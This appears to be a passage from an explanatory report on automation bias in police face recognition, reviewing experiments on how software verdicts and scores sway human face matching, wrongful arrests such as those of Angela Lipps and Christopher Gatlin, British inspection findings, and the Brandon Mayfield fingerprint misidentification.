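The groups made different kinds of mistakes. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" answered "same" more readily and so missed more mismatches. Their judgments shifted toward "same" early in the session, even in the answers they gave before seeing the verdict. The judgments of people who saw scores shifted much more slowly.

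A further experiment makes it doubtful that the plain verdicts caused the bias. The 111 people who rated similarity also judged every pair without software, and they leaned towards "same" about as much as the group given plain verdicts. The bias probably came mostly from the large number of matching pairs, and the scores partly offset it.

Scores also helped people judge when to rely on the software. Participants who saw a score became much more confident in the software's answer when the score was far from 0.5, and their confidence changed less when it was close. The correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68 for same-person pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. For people who saw only the verdict, both correlations were close to zero, so they gained as much confidence on pairs the software had barely got right as on the easy ones.

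A passport gate fits these conditions better than a police search does. An operator who goes through 50 faces and usually rejects all of them is constantly reminded that the list contains strangers. An investigator who receives only the operator's choice lacks those reminders and may see few wrong matches. Better software could make the operator's job more like the passport officer's, because the operator would have to notice a rare false match after a long series of correct ones.

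Police also work under time pressure. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, a 2025 paper on human-algorithm teams, reports that people relied more on the algorithm when they had less time to match faces.

### Poor pictures and steady confidence

When a face is covered or blurred, the operator has less information, so the software's verdict can influence the answer more. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, measured this by adding a digital mask to one face in each pair. They used the same kind of 12-pair test as Howard and colleagues, again with arbitrary verdicts. Their first study had 150 participants and their second had 497.

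In the second study, participants were also told that the software was right either 65% or 95% of the time. Its verdicts were actually right half the time. The table gives the share of strangers that people accepted and the shift in the criterion *c* between a "same" and a "different" verdict.

| Condition | Strangers accepted after "different" | Strangers accepted after "same" | Shift in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
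| No mask | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Mask | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Mask, told 65% accurate | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |
| Mask, told 95% accurate | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |

Masks more than doubled the influence of the software's verdict. When accuracy was not mentioned, people accepted a third of the masked strangers as matches if the verdict was "same" and an eighth if it was "different". The picture in Christopher Gatlin's case was similar, showing a hooded man with part of his face covered.

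Barragan and colleagues conclude that people should know the software can be wrong, because the shift was smaller when they told participants an accuracy rate. The difference was statistically significant only when the stated rate was 65%. For a police search, the results for "same" verdicts matter most, since the software proposes every candidate as a possible match. There, the warning gave hardly any protection, reducing the share of strangers accepted as matches from 33% to 29% or 32%. It mainly made people rely less on "different" verdicts. It did not make them better at telling the faces apart, since accuracy with masks was between 63% and 70% in both studies.

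People did not notice how much less accurate they had become. In the first study, accuracy was about 80% without masks and 63–70% with them, but the average strength of the ratings was 1.88 out of 3 in both conditions. The second study found a small drop in confidence, from 2.11 among people who saw unmasked faces without verdicts to 1.97 and 1.94 in the groups that saw masked faces. The first study had only about 50 people per group and might have missed a drop of that size. Accuracy fell by around 10 points over the same comparison, so the drop in confidence was far too small to warn a colleague who relied on that confidence.

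However, Curley and colleagues found that people who were more confident overall were also somewhat more accurate, with correlations of 0.35 when a picture showed the man they had seen in a video and 0.27 when it showed someone else. The 195 online participants watched short videos of a man walking down a corridor, filmed to resemble security camera footage. After each video, they read that a super-recogniser had said the next picture matched the man, had said it did not, or had not seen it. They then saw the picture and decided for themselves whether it matched.

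The super-recogniser's false "no match" lowered accuracy more here than the false "match", which is the error that leads to a wrongful arrest. When the picture did show the man, participants got 4.94 out of 6 right with no statement and 4.53 after reading that it was not him. When it showed somebody else, they got 4.72 right with no statement and 4.53 after reading that it was him, but this second difference was not significant.

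Curley and colleagues also compared clear and low-resolution videos. Participants were less accurate with the low-resolution ones, but the statements did not affect their accuracy significantly more than with the clear ones. This contrasts with the result for masks, but the tasks differed in several ways. Curley's participants had to remember a moving figure, while Barragan's had both faces in front of them. It is therefore too early to say that every kind of poor picture makes a verdict more influential.

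### The pull of rank and score

A candidate list ranks the faces and attaches a number to each, but rarely gives a plain verdict. Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the numbers affect what people see and whom they choose. They recruited 156 adults in the United States online and excluded seven who guessed the study's purpose, leaving 149. Each participant acted as a facial examiner in two simulated searches. In each search, they compared a suspect's picture from a real surveillance camera with three candidates.

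All six candidates were lookalikes the researchers had found with an image search, and presumably innocent, so the correct answer was always "none of them". In one search the crime was an armed robbery, the faces were of White men, and the researchers randomly assigned the three candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

Participants rated how similar each candidate looked to the suspect, on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the same face as more similar when it had a higher score beside it. The candidate with a score of 98 got an average rating of 4.21, the one with 90 got 3.58 and the one with 84 got 3.20. Both drops were statistically significant.

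The choice of suspect did not follow the ratings. Of the 149 participants, 37 correctly answered that none of the men was the robber, two gave no answer and 110 picked somebody. Of those 110, 34.5% picked the candidate with a score of 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

This null result rules out a large effect of these particular scores on who gets picked, but not a moderate one. With 110 choices, the 95% margin of error puts the true share for the top-scoring candidate somewhere between about 26% and 43%. Several features of the design also limit what it can tell us about a real search:

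- No group saw the faces without scores. The scores may have encouraged people to pick somebody, without affecting whom they picked, and the study cannot detect this.
- All three scores were high. A candidate with 84 may have seemed like a good match too, while a real list can contain much larger gaps.
- The highest score always belonged to the first face on the page, so the ratings show the combined effect of score and position. A police list combines them in the same way, but it means that the number alone may have had less effect than the ratings suggest.
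- There were only three candidates, and none of them looked very much like the suspect. The differences between them may have been big enough to outweigh a number.

The study is good evidence that scores change how alike two faces look, but it gives no evidence that they make people choose the wrong man. The change could still matter later if an officer writes in a report that the candidate closely resembles the suspect and a prosecutor relies on that description. Rank did change people's choices in fingerprint work, where examiners have been more likely to pick whichever print was at the top of a shuffled list.

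Scores helped people in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, where they came from a real system that was always right, but misled people in Stewart and Kukucka's, where they were random. A real police score lies somewhere in between, because it carries information about resemblance but will also be high for a lookalike.

In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested 180 untrained people using lists of 50 faces modelled on SARI, the Italian police's face search system. Participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in ten lists, half of which did not contain it. Some groups saw no similarity percentages, some saw them, and some saw them but were told to ignore them. The layout also varied, from a grid to one face at a time.

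Overall, the percentages had no significant effect on accuracy, but the results varied by layout. When people viewed the faces one at a time, they picked a wrong person from 24% of the lists that lacked the target without percentages, 44% with percentages, and 52% with percentages and an instruction to ignore them. With the grid, the figures were 31%, 30% and 22%. These patterns could easily be chance, as each of the nine groups had only 20 people and the interaction was not significant (*p* = 0.08).

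Among participants who viewed the faces one at a time, those told to ignore the percentages opened about 47 side-by-side comparisons over the session, compared with about 27 in the other groups. People who made more comparisons tended to do slightly worse. Naser and colleagues suggest that trying to ignore a number uses up attention, though people may also have made more comparisons because they found the task harder.

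These experiments give no evidence that telling operators to disregard the scores, as Police Scotland does, is enough. Fysh and Bindemann's students could not ignore a label when they tried to, and the Italian results are too noisy to show whether people can ignore a percentage.

### What the officer knows about the candidate

Stewart and Kukucka's other simulated search tested contextual bias. The crime was a robbery, and the suspect and three candidates were Black men. Instead of a score, the screen showed a short biography of each candidate. One had convictions for similar crimes and had recently been paroled, one was already in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned the biographies at random.

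The biographies affected the ratings less than the scores did. The man with convictions averaged 3.53, the prisoner 3.22 and the Coast Guard veteran 3.14. The overall effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.058), but the difference between the man with convictions and the veteran was significant.

The biographical details had a much bigger effect on the choice. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody in this search, 51.2% chose the man with convictions, 22.6% chose the veteran, and 26.2% chose the man who was in prison at the time and could not have done it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" but missed the dates. That seems likely, since only 21 of the 149 participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item test of what they had read.

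The study can't establish that a story about a person is more persuasive than a number, because the scores always went with White faces and the biographies with Black faces. Most participants were White, and people find it harder to compare faces of another race, so the participants may have been more open to outside information when the faces were Black. Stewart and Kukucka mention both explanations and say their design cannot separate them.

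A man who has robbed shops before may be more likely to have robbed the one under investigation, so his criminal record can be relevant. But an operator who knows about the record may see a stronger resemblance because of it, and the investigator may then treat the resemblance and the record as separate reasons for suspicion, counting the record twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn about this kind of double counting. They also cite a study in which DNA analysts who knew about a suspect's plea deal interpreted a mixed sample differently from analysts who did not.

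Police search custody photographs, so some information of this kind is almost always available. The New York procedure, for instance, requires the investigator to run a background check on the candidate. If the investigator compares the two faces again afterwards, what the check turned up may affect how alike they look.

Prejudice could make the problem worse for some groups. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe research by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, though they showed no general automation bias. The research did not involve faces, but if the same thing happened with candidate lists, operators would be least likely to question the software's false matches for Black and Asian people. Both groups got more false matches than White people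 did at the looser settings in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

### Would trained users do better?

The participants in these experiments were students, paid volunteers and people recruited online. They judged a few faces, often for less than half an hour, and their mistakes could not lead to an arrest. Howard's and Barragan's results both rest on 12 pairs of faces, and Stewart and Kukucka's on two suspects. The experiments also usually assigned wrong verdicts arbitrarily, so many went to pairs that real software would have got right and few to the close lookalikes that it gets wrong.

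A professional might do better. Stewart and Kukucka cite some evidence that facial examiners make more cautious decisions than novices, which would help them reject a weak candidate. Examiners can also take much longer over a comparison and may know more about how the software fails.

However, skill may not make people more resistant to bias. Stewart and Kukucka mention an experiment at a mock crime scene, in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as undergraduates. Curley and colleagues gave their participants a standard test of face memory and found that people with higher scores were no less influenced by the supposed opinion of a super-recogniser. The face memory study is weak evidence about real specialists, because only one of its 195 participants scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser and the test scores did not predict overall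 accuracy in the task. Curley and colleagues knew of no earlier research on whether outside information biases super-recognisers who work for the police.

Many of the people who use the software are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Across seven federal agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches. The experiments are a reasonable guide to how those users might behave, but a much less certain guide to how a forensic examiner would.

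## What has over-trust led to in real cases?

In the experiments, a score or a verdict changed how people compared two faces. Real cases show what can follow, including jail for the wrong person, but they are weaker evidence about causes. An investigator who arrests the wrong person after a match may have trusted the software too much, or may build weak cases with or without software. Much of the public record also comes from lawsuits, which give one side's account.

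### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. A West Fargo investigator ran a face search on the photograph from one of the fake cards, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. The software, Clearview AI, searches billions of pictures copied from the internet. It returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

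West Fargo police gave the result to Fargo police at their request. West Fargo did not send the prosecutor any charges against Lipps over the fraud in its own city, and told MPR News (2026) that its detectives lacked the evidence to charge anyone. Lipps claims in her lawsuit that a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect but declined to seek a warrant because nothing corroborated the match.

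A Fargo police detective followed up the lead by comparing the bank's surveillance video with Lipps's social media accounts and the photograph on her Tennessee driving licence, according to local reporting cited in Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). The detective reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Nobody from the department contacted her before the arrest, according to PPC Land, a trade news site.

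A person did review the match, but only by looking for more resemblance. If Clearview wrongly returned one stranger in every 100 million comparisons, a rate chosen only for illustration, a search of a billion photographs would return about 10 strangers. Even if the thief's picture was in the gallery and the software had a 90% chance of returning it, each candidate would have only about an 8% chance of being the thief. Body type and hairstyle add some information because the software compares only faces. If one innocent candidate in three shared the thief's build and hair, the probability for a candidate who matched on both would rise to about 21%.

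The detectives also wrongly assumed that West Fargo had submitted the surveillance photographs, according to Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), he says they thought those pictures had gone to North Dakota's state-run system. West Fargo had instead searched the photograph on the fake card, and a person who carries a fake card may not be the person pictured on it. Even an accurate search could therefore have led police to somebody who had never been near the bank.

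The state's attorney's office then reviewed the case, and Fargo police obtained a warrant. Lipps alleges that the police presented the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had independently verified it. If that is true, the prosecutor and the judge had little chance of noticing how weak the case was.

US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail or an interview. In North Dakota she faced eight felony charges and a $100,000 bond, until her lawyer produced bank records that supported her claim that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges, and she left jail on 24 December.

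She was detained for 163 days, which most reports round up to nearly six months. According to Gulf News, court records indicate that part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also for probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. The match led to her arrest but may not account for every day she spent there.

Fargo police have acknowledged errors in the investigation. At a press conference in March 2026, Zibolski did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. The department stopped using West Fargo's results and promised training for its investigators. Under its new process, a supervisor or unit commander can suggest further enquiries before a case goes to the prosecutor.

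Other parts of the story are still allegations. Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026, and the city has declined to comment. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* quotes her complaint, which claims that she did not look like the woman in the video and that no bank witness identified her. She also says that she has a neck tattoo and the woman in the footage did not. The footage should show whether she is right about the tattoo, and a mismatch in a visible tattoo would have been a strong reason to reject her as a candidate.

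The missing check in Lipps's case was corroboration. She says her financial records would have shown where she was if anybody had looked, and the records her lawyer later produced suggest she is right. According to her complaint, West Fargo and state policies prohibit officers from relying only on a face match.

This case is unusually informative because the Fargo and West Fargo police had the same software result and only Fargo pursued it. The comparison is imperfect because each department was investigating thefts in its own city, and Fargo may have had more evidence about the thief. But the result did not force either department to seek a warrant.

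### Christopher Gatlin

Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail, accused of assaulting a 62-year-old security guard in St. Louis, after software matched him to a blurred picture of a partly covered face.

Unlike the Fargo detective, the officers in this case did look for a witness. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* describes how they took a stack of photographs to the guard, who had suffered a concussion and been conscious for only part of the attack. He first picked someone other than Gatlin. The officers steered him away from that choice and asked him to keep looking until he picked Gatlin.

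Anyone who read only the result would have seen two pieces of evidence, a software match and an eyewitness identification, but the identification was close to worthless. An identification supports a case only to the extent that the witness is more likely to make it if the suspect is guilty. If officers keep asking until the witness chooses a particular man, the witness will choose him whether or not he is guilty, so the choice does not change the odds of guilt. The guard's first answer, which officers did not influence as far as is known, was evidence against Gatlin's guilt, though weak because of the guard's injury.

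Even a properly run lineup would have added little evidence, because the software had already selected Gatlin for his resemblance to the man in the picture.

Somebody should have rejected the probe image as too poor to search, and the officers should not have influenced the witness. Techdirt, which is very critical of police use of face recognition, infers from the officers' behaviour that they wanted the guard to pick Gatlin. But the officers may have believed that the guard had made a mistake and that they were helping him correct it. If so, the case is an example of over-trust, because they relied on the match to judge the guard's identification, which should have been a test of the match.

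### Jason Killinger

A casino in Reno, Nevada, used face recognition to look for people it had banned, and in 2023 the system matched Jason Killinger with one of them. He showed a police officer a valid driving licence in his own name, but the officer believed the alert and arrested him. Killinger later sued the officer.

The Reno case comes closest to the textbook definition of automation bias, because the officer had contrary evidence at hand. It was an official document with a name and a photograph, and the officer gave it less weight than the alert. In Fargo, police had not looked for the bank records, and in St. Louis they had only an injured witness.

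A licence can be fake, so the officer had some reason to be suspicious. But suppose the alert alone made it 90% likely that Killinger was the banned man, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that nearly every innocent visitor carries a licence in his own name, while only one banned visitor in 200 carries a convincing licence in another name. The licence then divides the odds by about 200, to 0.045, and the probability falls from 90% to about 4%. Killinger would still probably be the banned man only if the alert were almost never wrong or if fake licences were common among the people the casino had banned. The officer could have tested the suspicion by checking the licence with the state office that issues licences.

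The check that failed was the officer's decision on the spot, the same step that British police rely on after a live alert. A city prosecutor's office later doubted the identification, which shows that a prosecutor can act as a real check, although the doubts came too late to prevent the arrest. The Reno prosecutors probably had an easier task than those in North Dakota, because Killinger's licence had shown a different name from the start, whereas in Fargo nobody had collected the evidence that contradicted the match.

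### Alvi Choudhury

Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton for a burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police had used face recognition to match him to security camera footage, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). Choudhury says he has never been to Milton Keynes. The police held him for nine hours, according to Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against surveillance.

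The officers say they made their own visual assessment before the arrest, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. That makes the case more troubling than the other three, in which critics can point to a step that somebody skipped or corrupted. Here, a person apparently reviewed the match, as the official account of British face searching requires, and agreed with it.

The acceptance rates that Howard and colleagues measured after a verdict of "same" give a rough idea of how strong such an assessment is as evidence. Agreement from somebody as accurate as their volunteers multiplies the odds that a candidate is the offender by about 2.9 (0.72/0.25), which would raise a 4% chance to about 11%. Trained officers might do better, and the volunteers' pairs were deliberately difficult, but a candidate from a gallery of millions is usually a difficult comparison too.

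As in Fargo, police did not check the match against other evidence. Before arresting Choudhury, they could have asked him where he was at the time of the burglary or looked for something that linked him to Milton Keynes. They may have had other information that they have not made public, but from what is known, the case shows how a force can follow the rule that a person must verify the match while ignoring the rule that the match is only a lead.

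The distance between the suspect and the crime also matters in the Lipps and Choudhury cases. A witness who misidentifies somebody usually chooses from a handful of local suspects, while a face search can pick out a stranger from across the country. That ought to make investigators more cautious, because most burglars and bank thieves in a city probably have some connection to it, while few innocent people in a national gallery do.

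### How often do American police skip corroboration?

The best evidence about ordinary practice in the United States is a Washington Post review of police records, published in January 2025. It found 23 departments with detailed records of how they used face recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence connecting those people to the crime.

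Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, made at least one arrest without corroboration. This is a share of departments, not of cases, and it does not measure how many of those arrested were innocent, because an arrest without corroboration can still catch the right person. The 23 departments are not a random sample, since many others do not keep or release detailed records. Departments that keep good records may well be more careful than the rest, in which case the true share would be higher.

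The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group that wants to ban police use of the technology, concluded from the review that officers "routinely" ignore the protocol and arrest the computer's most likely match. Most of the departments whose records could reveal this practice had done it at least once, so the problem goes well beyond a few careless detectives, but the count of departments does not establish how routine it is.

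Known wrongful arrests are much rarer. Published counts for the United States range from nine to 16 or more. The latest count, at least 16, comes from Clare Garvie, a lawyer at the Policing Project, an American research group, and was reported on 29 September 2026 in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. Garvie said the errors often happen when officers do nothing more to verify the result.

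The counts differ partly because they come from different dates and partly because their compilers have to decide which cases qualify. Killinger's arrest, for instance, followed a casino's search, so a list limited to police searches would leave it out. In Gatlin's case, an eyewitness also identified him, so it is debatable whether the match or the lineup caused the arrest.

### What British inspectors found

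HMICFRS inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on retrospective face searches, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", as quoted by LBC. Investigators also did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. The inspectors visited seven forces, including London's Metropolitan Police, and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026. The Home Secretary had requested the inspection in November 2025, and HMICFRS published its findings a year later.

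HMICFRS inspectors did not find that wrongful arrests were common, but police forces' records were too poor to show that they were rare. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the known bias in the software had contributed to any wrongful arrests. This makes the police commissioners' earlier statement that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case less reassuring.

There are enough searches for rare mistakes to matter. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, reports HMICFRS figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, with 74% returning at least one possible match. Somebody therefore had to decide whether a face was the right one in about 216,000 searches.

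Most of those faces were probably of the wrong person. Police Scotland confirmed a match in about one search in 67. If British forces as a whole did so at the same rate, about 4,300 of the 291,341 searches would end in a confirmed match, and operators would have had to reject every candidate in the other 211,000 or so that returned any. The Scottish count is incomplete, so the real number of confirmed matches could easily be several times higher, but operators would still be rejecting every candidate in most of those searches.

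The 74% also suggests that the software's threshold is still low. It is higher than the 56% that police recorded before they raised the threshold in 2024, though different pictures or a different counting method could explain some of the increase.

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, which at the current volume would come to about 2,900 a year. LBC gives the National Police Chiefs' Council's figures for how many did so:

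| Result | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the national database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Only 12 of the 43 local police forces in England and Wales showed that they had done at least the minimum. Some of the 22 forces with missing or incomplete returns may have carried out audits without reporting them properly. The seven without an auditor presumably could not have done any.

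A Home Office survey published alongside the inspection asked the database's users what they knew. According to Biometric Update, 779 people answered, or 13% of those eligible. About a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about the legal status of a match, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year.

Only 13% responded, so the respondents may not be representative. People interested in the subject are probably more likely to complete such a survey and to know more about it, so the true share who did not know the law could be higher than a third. It could also be lower, because users who felt badly trained might have been keener to reply. Even if every non-respondent knew the law, about 260 people with access to the database did not.

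The survey also covered the database's operators, the group with the most training. HMICFRS found that existing guidance and training are mostly for them, but investigators decide whether to arrest someone. An operator who knows the rule cannot protect the candidate if the investigator who receives the name does not know it.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found similar gaps. Its *Facial recognition in policing* describes audits of five police operations that showed some good practice but inconsistent compliance. The forces generally had a documented lawful basis for what they did. The ICO made 107 recommendations, of which the forces fully accepted 93 and partly accepted 14, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*.

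Compliance was better for live recognition than for retrospective searches. Greater Manchester Police received a "reasonable" rating for live recognition but only a "limited" one for retrospective searches, because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who did what. The force ran 5,290 face searches on that database in 2023–24. The audits concern data protection, so a poor rating is not evidence that the force arrested the wrong people. But if nobody has defined who must check a match, the operator and the investigator may each assume that the other does it.

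HMICFRS made 16 recommendations. It wants every force to have a policy on face searches by mid-2027, and a national system with mandatory training by the end of that year. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the national database for the police chiefs, said work had already begun in the areas the inspectors highlighted.

### Why known cases cannot give an error rate

Dividing the number of known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would produce a figure that means very little. It would be tiny whether the count is the 16 American cases or the two that Big Brother Watch names in Britain (Choudhury and a roofer from London whom police took to court).

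A useful error rate would be the share of people arrested after a match who are innocent, since most searches do not lead to an arrest and so cannot lead to a wrongful one. Nobody knows how many arrests follow a match, and the count of wrongful arrests is incomplete because it includes only cases that became public.

Let *A* be the number of arrests after a match, *e* the share of them that are wrong, and *d* the probability that a wrongful arrest becomes publicly known. The expected number of known cases is *K* = *A* × *e* × *d*. Only *K* is available, and it is about 16 for the United States. The table uses invented figures for *A* and *d* to show some values of *e* that would fit this number.

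| Arrests after a match | Share of wrongful arrests that become known | Wrongful arrests in total | Share of arrests that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | All | 16 | 0.03% |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10 | 160 | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 160 | 3.2% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 800 | 16% |

The same 16 cases could therefore come from a system that almost never fails or from one that is wrong in about one arrest in six.

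*d* is probably well below 1. Defendants may never learn that police ran a search. Some people plead guilty to crimes they did not commit, and prosecutors drop other cases without anybody finding out why the police suspected the wrong person. Nate Freed-Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which has represented people in such cases, says that some police deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

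Known cases also probably overrepresent people whose innocence was easy to prove. Lipps could show that she had been in another state. Someone falsely matched who lived a mile from the bank, used cash and spent the afternoon alone at home would have had a much harder time proving their innocence, even though the software's mistake was the same.

Police could collect some of the missing numbers but mostly have not. Police Scotland does not track what becomes of its matches and has no figures for its false positives and negatives, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish police hold almost no data on facial recognition use*. The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition. HMICFRS has recommended that the police chiefs decide by the end of 2027 what forces must record about their searches, so that officials can assess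 outcomes.

To calculate a real error rate, a police force would need to follow each search from the candidate list to the end of the case and record which candidates turned out to be wrong and how police found out. This would still miss some errors, because a wrongful conviction would count as a success.

### The benefits, and the case for blaming the police

Police and ministers argue that a fair account must include the crimes that face recognition helps to solve. HMICFRS agrees that it can be valuable and proportionate when forces use it appropriately. Investigators can use it to identify missing and dead people as well as suspects. HMICFRS also points out that searches have reduced the need to publish pictures of suspects in the media. This protects the privacy of people whose faces would otherwise have appeared in the news.

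The size of the benefit is harder to measure. The Home Office says that police catch thousands of dangerous criminals with face recognition each year. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* compares this claim with 962 arrests from live recognition in London in the year to September 2025, and perhaps a few dozen elsewhere, where records are patchy. Retrospective searches could account for the rest, but forces gave HMICFRS too little information to confirm it. HMICFRS found that forces generally could not show clearly that these searches had improved their performance. A year earlier, it had urged police to search more often.

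Between April 2024 and March 2025, London's Metropolitan Police received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of the identifications, and people made the rest, about 80%. New Statesman published the figures, which Mike Neville, a former detective who founded the force's unit of super-recognisers, obtained through a freedom of information request.

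Neville asks why the police are spending money on technology instead of staff, but his figures do not settle that question. Officers may have recognised many of the suspects easily because they had arrested them before, and the software may have identified people whom no officer knew. By his figures, software helped to identify about 2,000 images in a year in one force, which is a substantial contribution if the identifications were correct. The figures do not show how many of the identifications made by software or by people were correct.

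Defenders of the technology also argue that police, not the software, cause the wrongful arrests. Biometric Update, which covers the industry, responded to a critic who had cited the Washington Post's findings by arguing that the Post's investigation shows it is usually police who make the mistakes, not the software. It said the software is, if anything, too good at its job, because a search with a grainy picture is very likely to find people who look like the suspect. Clearview says its product is meant to provide leads, and Lipps's own complaint notes that vendors warn customers to corroborate their results.

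The four cases strongly support this argument. Officers steered an injured witness and ignored a valid licence without any prompt from software. West Fargo's detectives received the same result as Fargo's but did not seek a warrant. In the St. Louis case, even a perfect algorithm would have had very little information to use.

However, this argument does not answer the critic's point that nobody has independently tested how accurate the software is when used as police typically use it, with poor pictures and an officer who picks one face from a list. Without such a test, the industry cannot know that the software is rarely at fault in real searches. The industry's claim is strongest where police had obvious contrary evidence, and much weaker in a case such as Choudhury's, where officers looked at the two faces and agreed with the match.

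Dividing the blame also obscures how the two kinds of error combine. Nobody in Fargo would have had a reason to suspect a woman in Tennessee without the search, but the result would have been a useless lead if the detective had not made a mistake. If the software is good at finding lookalikes, an officer who compares the faces will often be unable to see that the match is wrong. A vendor's warning does not change that, and neither does a policy if a third of the system's users are unsure what a match proves.

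## Do fingerprints and image classifiers raise the same problem?

Fingerprint work has combined a computer search with a human comparison for decades, so there has been more time to discover its errors than those of face searches. The examiner marks features on the print from the crime scene, mostly points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The software then searches for known prints with a similar arrangement. In the FBI's system it returns the 10 or 20 closest, and the examiner compares them with the crime-scene print. Unlike a face match, the examiner's conclusion is evidence that a prosecutor can put to a jury.

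### Brandon Mayfield

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to the FBI. On 19 March, the FBI's laboratory identified it as the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, someone a court can detain to secure their testimony. On 19 May, Spanish police told the FBI that the print came from Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield left custody the next day, and the FBI apologised to him.

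The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, a chapter of the same review, reconstructs the error. Examiner Terry Green marked seven features on the Madrid print and searched a database of more than 47 million people. The search returned a list of 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Green compared the prints and charted 15 points on which they seemed to agree. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the identification. The head of the unit, Michael Wieners, also agreed, as did Kenneth Moses, a court-appointed independent expert.

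All four examiners looked at an unusually close non-match. Ten of Green's 15 points also matched Daoud's finger in position and in the number of ridges between them. Moses said he had never seen or read of prints from two people that shared even eight. The search made such a coincidence more likely, because it is designed to find the closest prints among millions, including those most likely to confuse an examiner. Ken Smith, who spent 14 years on a board that investigated mistaken identifications, told the Inspector General's investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 such mistakes and that all but one involved a candidate from a computer search.

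A close non-match also reduces the value of extra checkers. Suppose an examiner would wrongly accept an ordinary stranger's print once in 1,000 comparisons. Four examiners who erred independently would all accept it once in a trillion times. But if a stranger's print is so similar that each examiner has an even chance of accepting it, all four will do so one time in 16. These rates are invented, but they show why agreement among four experts can be much weaker evidence than it seems.

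The error began with the resemblance between the prints, but Green made it worse. After seeing Mayfield's clear print, he reinterpreted the blurred one to fit it, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General calls circular reasoning. He changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked before the search, and his original reading had been right for four of those five. Five of the 15 points he charted did not exist on Daoud's finger. Similarly, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability* that examiners were more likely to call a crime-scene print suitable for comparison when a known print was beside it, even if that print came from someone else.

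The examiners also explained away differences. The FBI's rule was that one unexplained difference ruled out an identification. Part of the Madrid print did not match Mayfield's finger anywhere, and the examiners decided this part came from a second touch, although the ridges ran consistently across the gap. One pair of features was 1.52 millimetres apart on the Madrid print and 1.09 on Mayfield's, which Green attributed to the finger slipping. Each explanation was plausible alone, but the examiners needed too many of them.

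### Did the examiners trust the machine too much?

A panel of fingerprint experts that the FBI convened in June 2004 thought that the power of the computer match had biased Green towards an identification. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General disagreed. The software had scored three other candidates higher than Mayfield. Green had also searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match, and all three FBI examiners knew that most searches end without an identification.

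This is good evidence that Green did not simply take the computer's first choice. The search still contributed to the Mayfield error by giving Green a misleading print. The error did not require special trust in the software, because an examiner who distrusted it could still have found the ten shared features persuasive.

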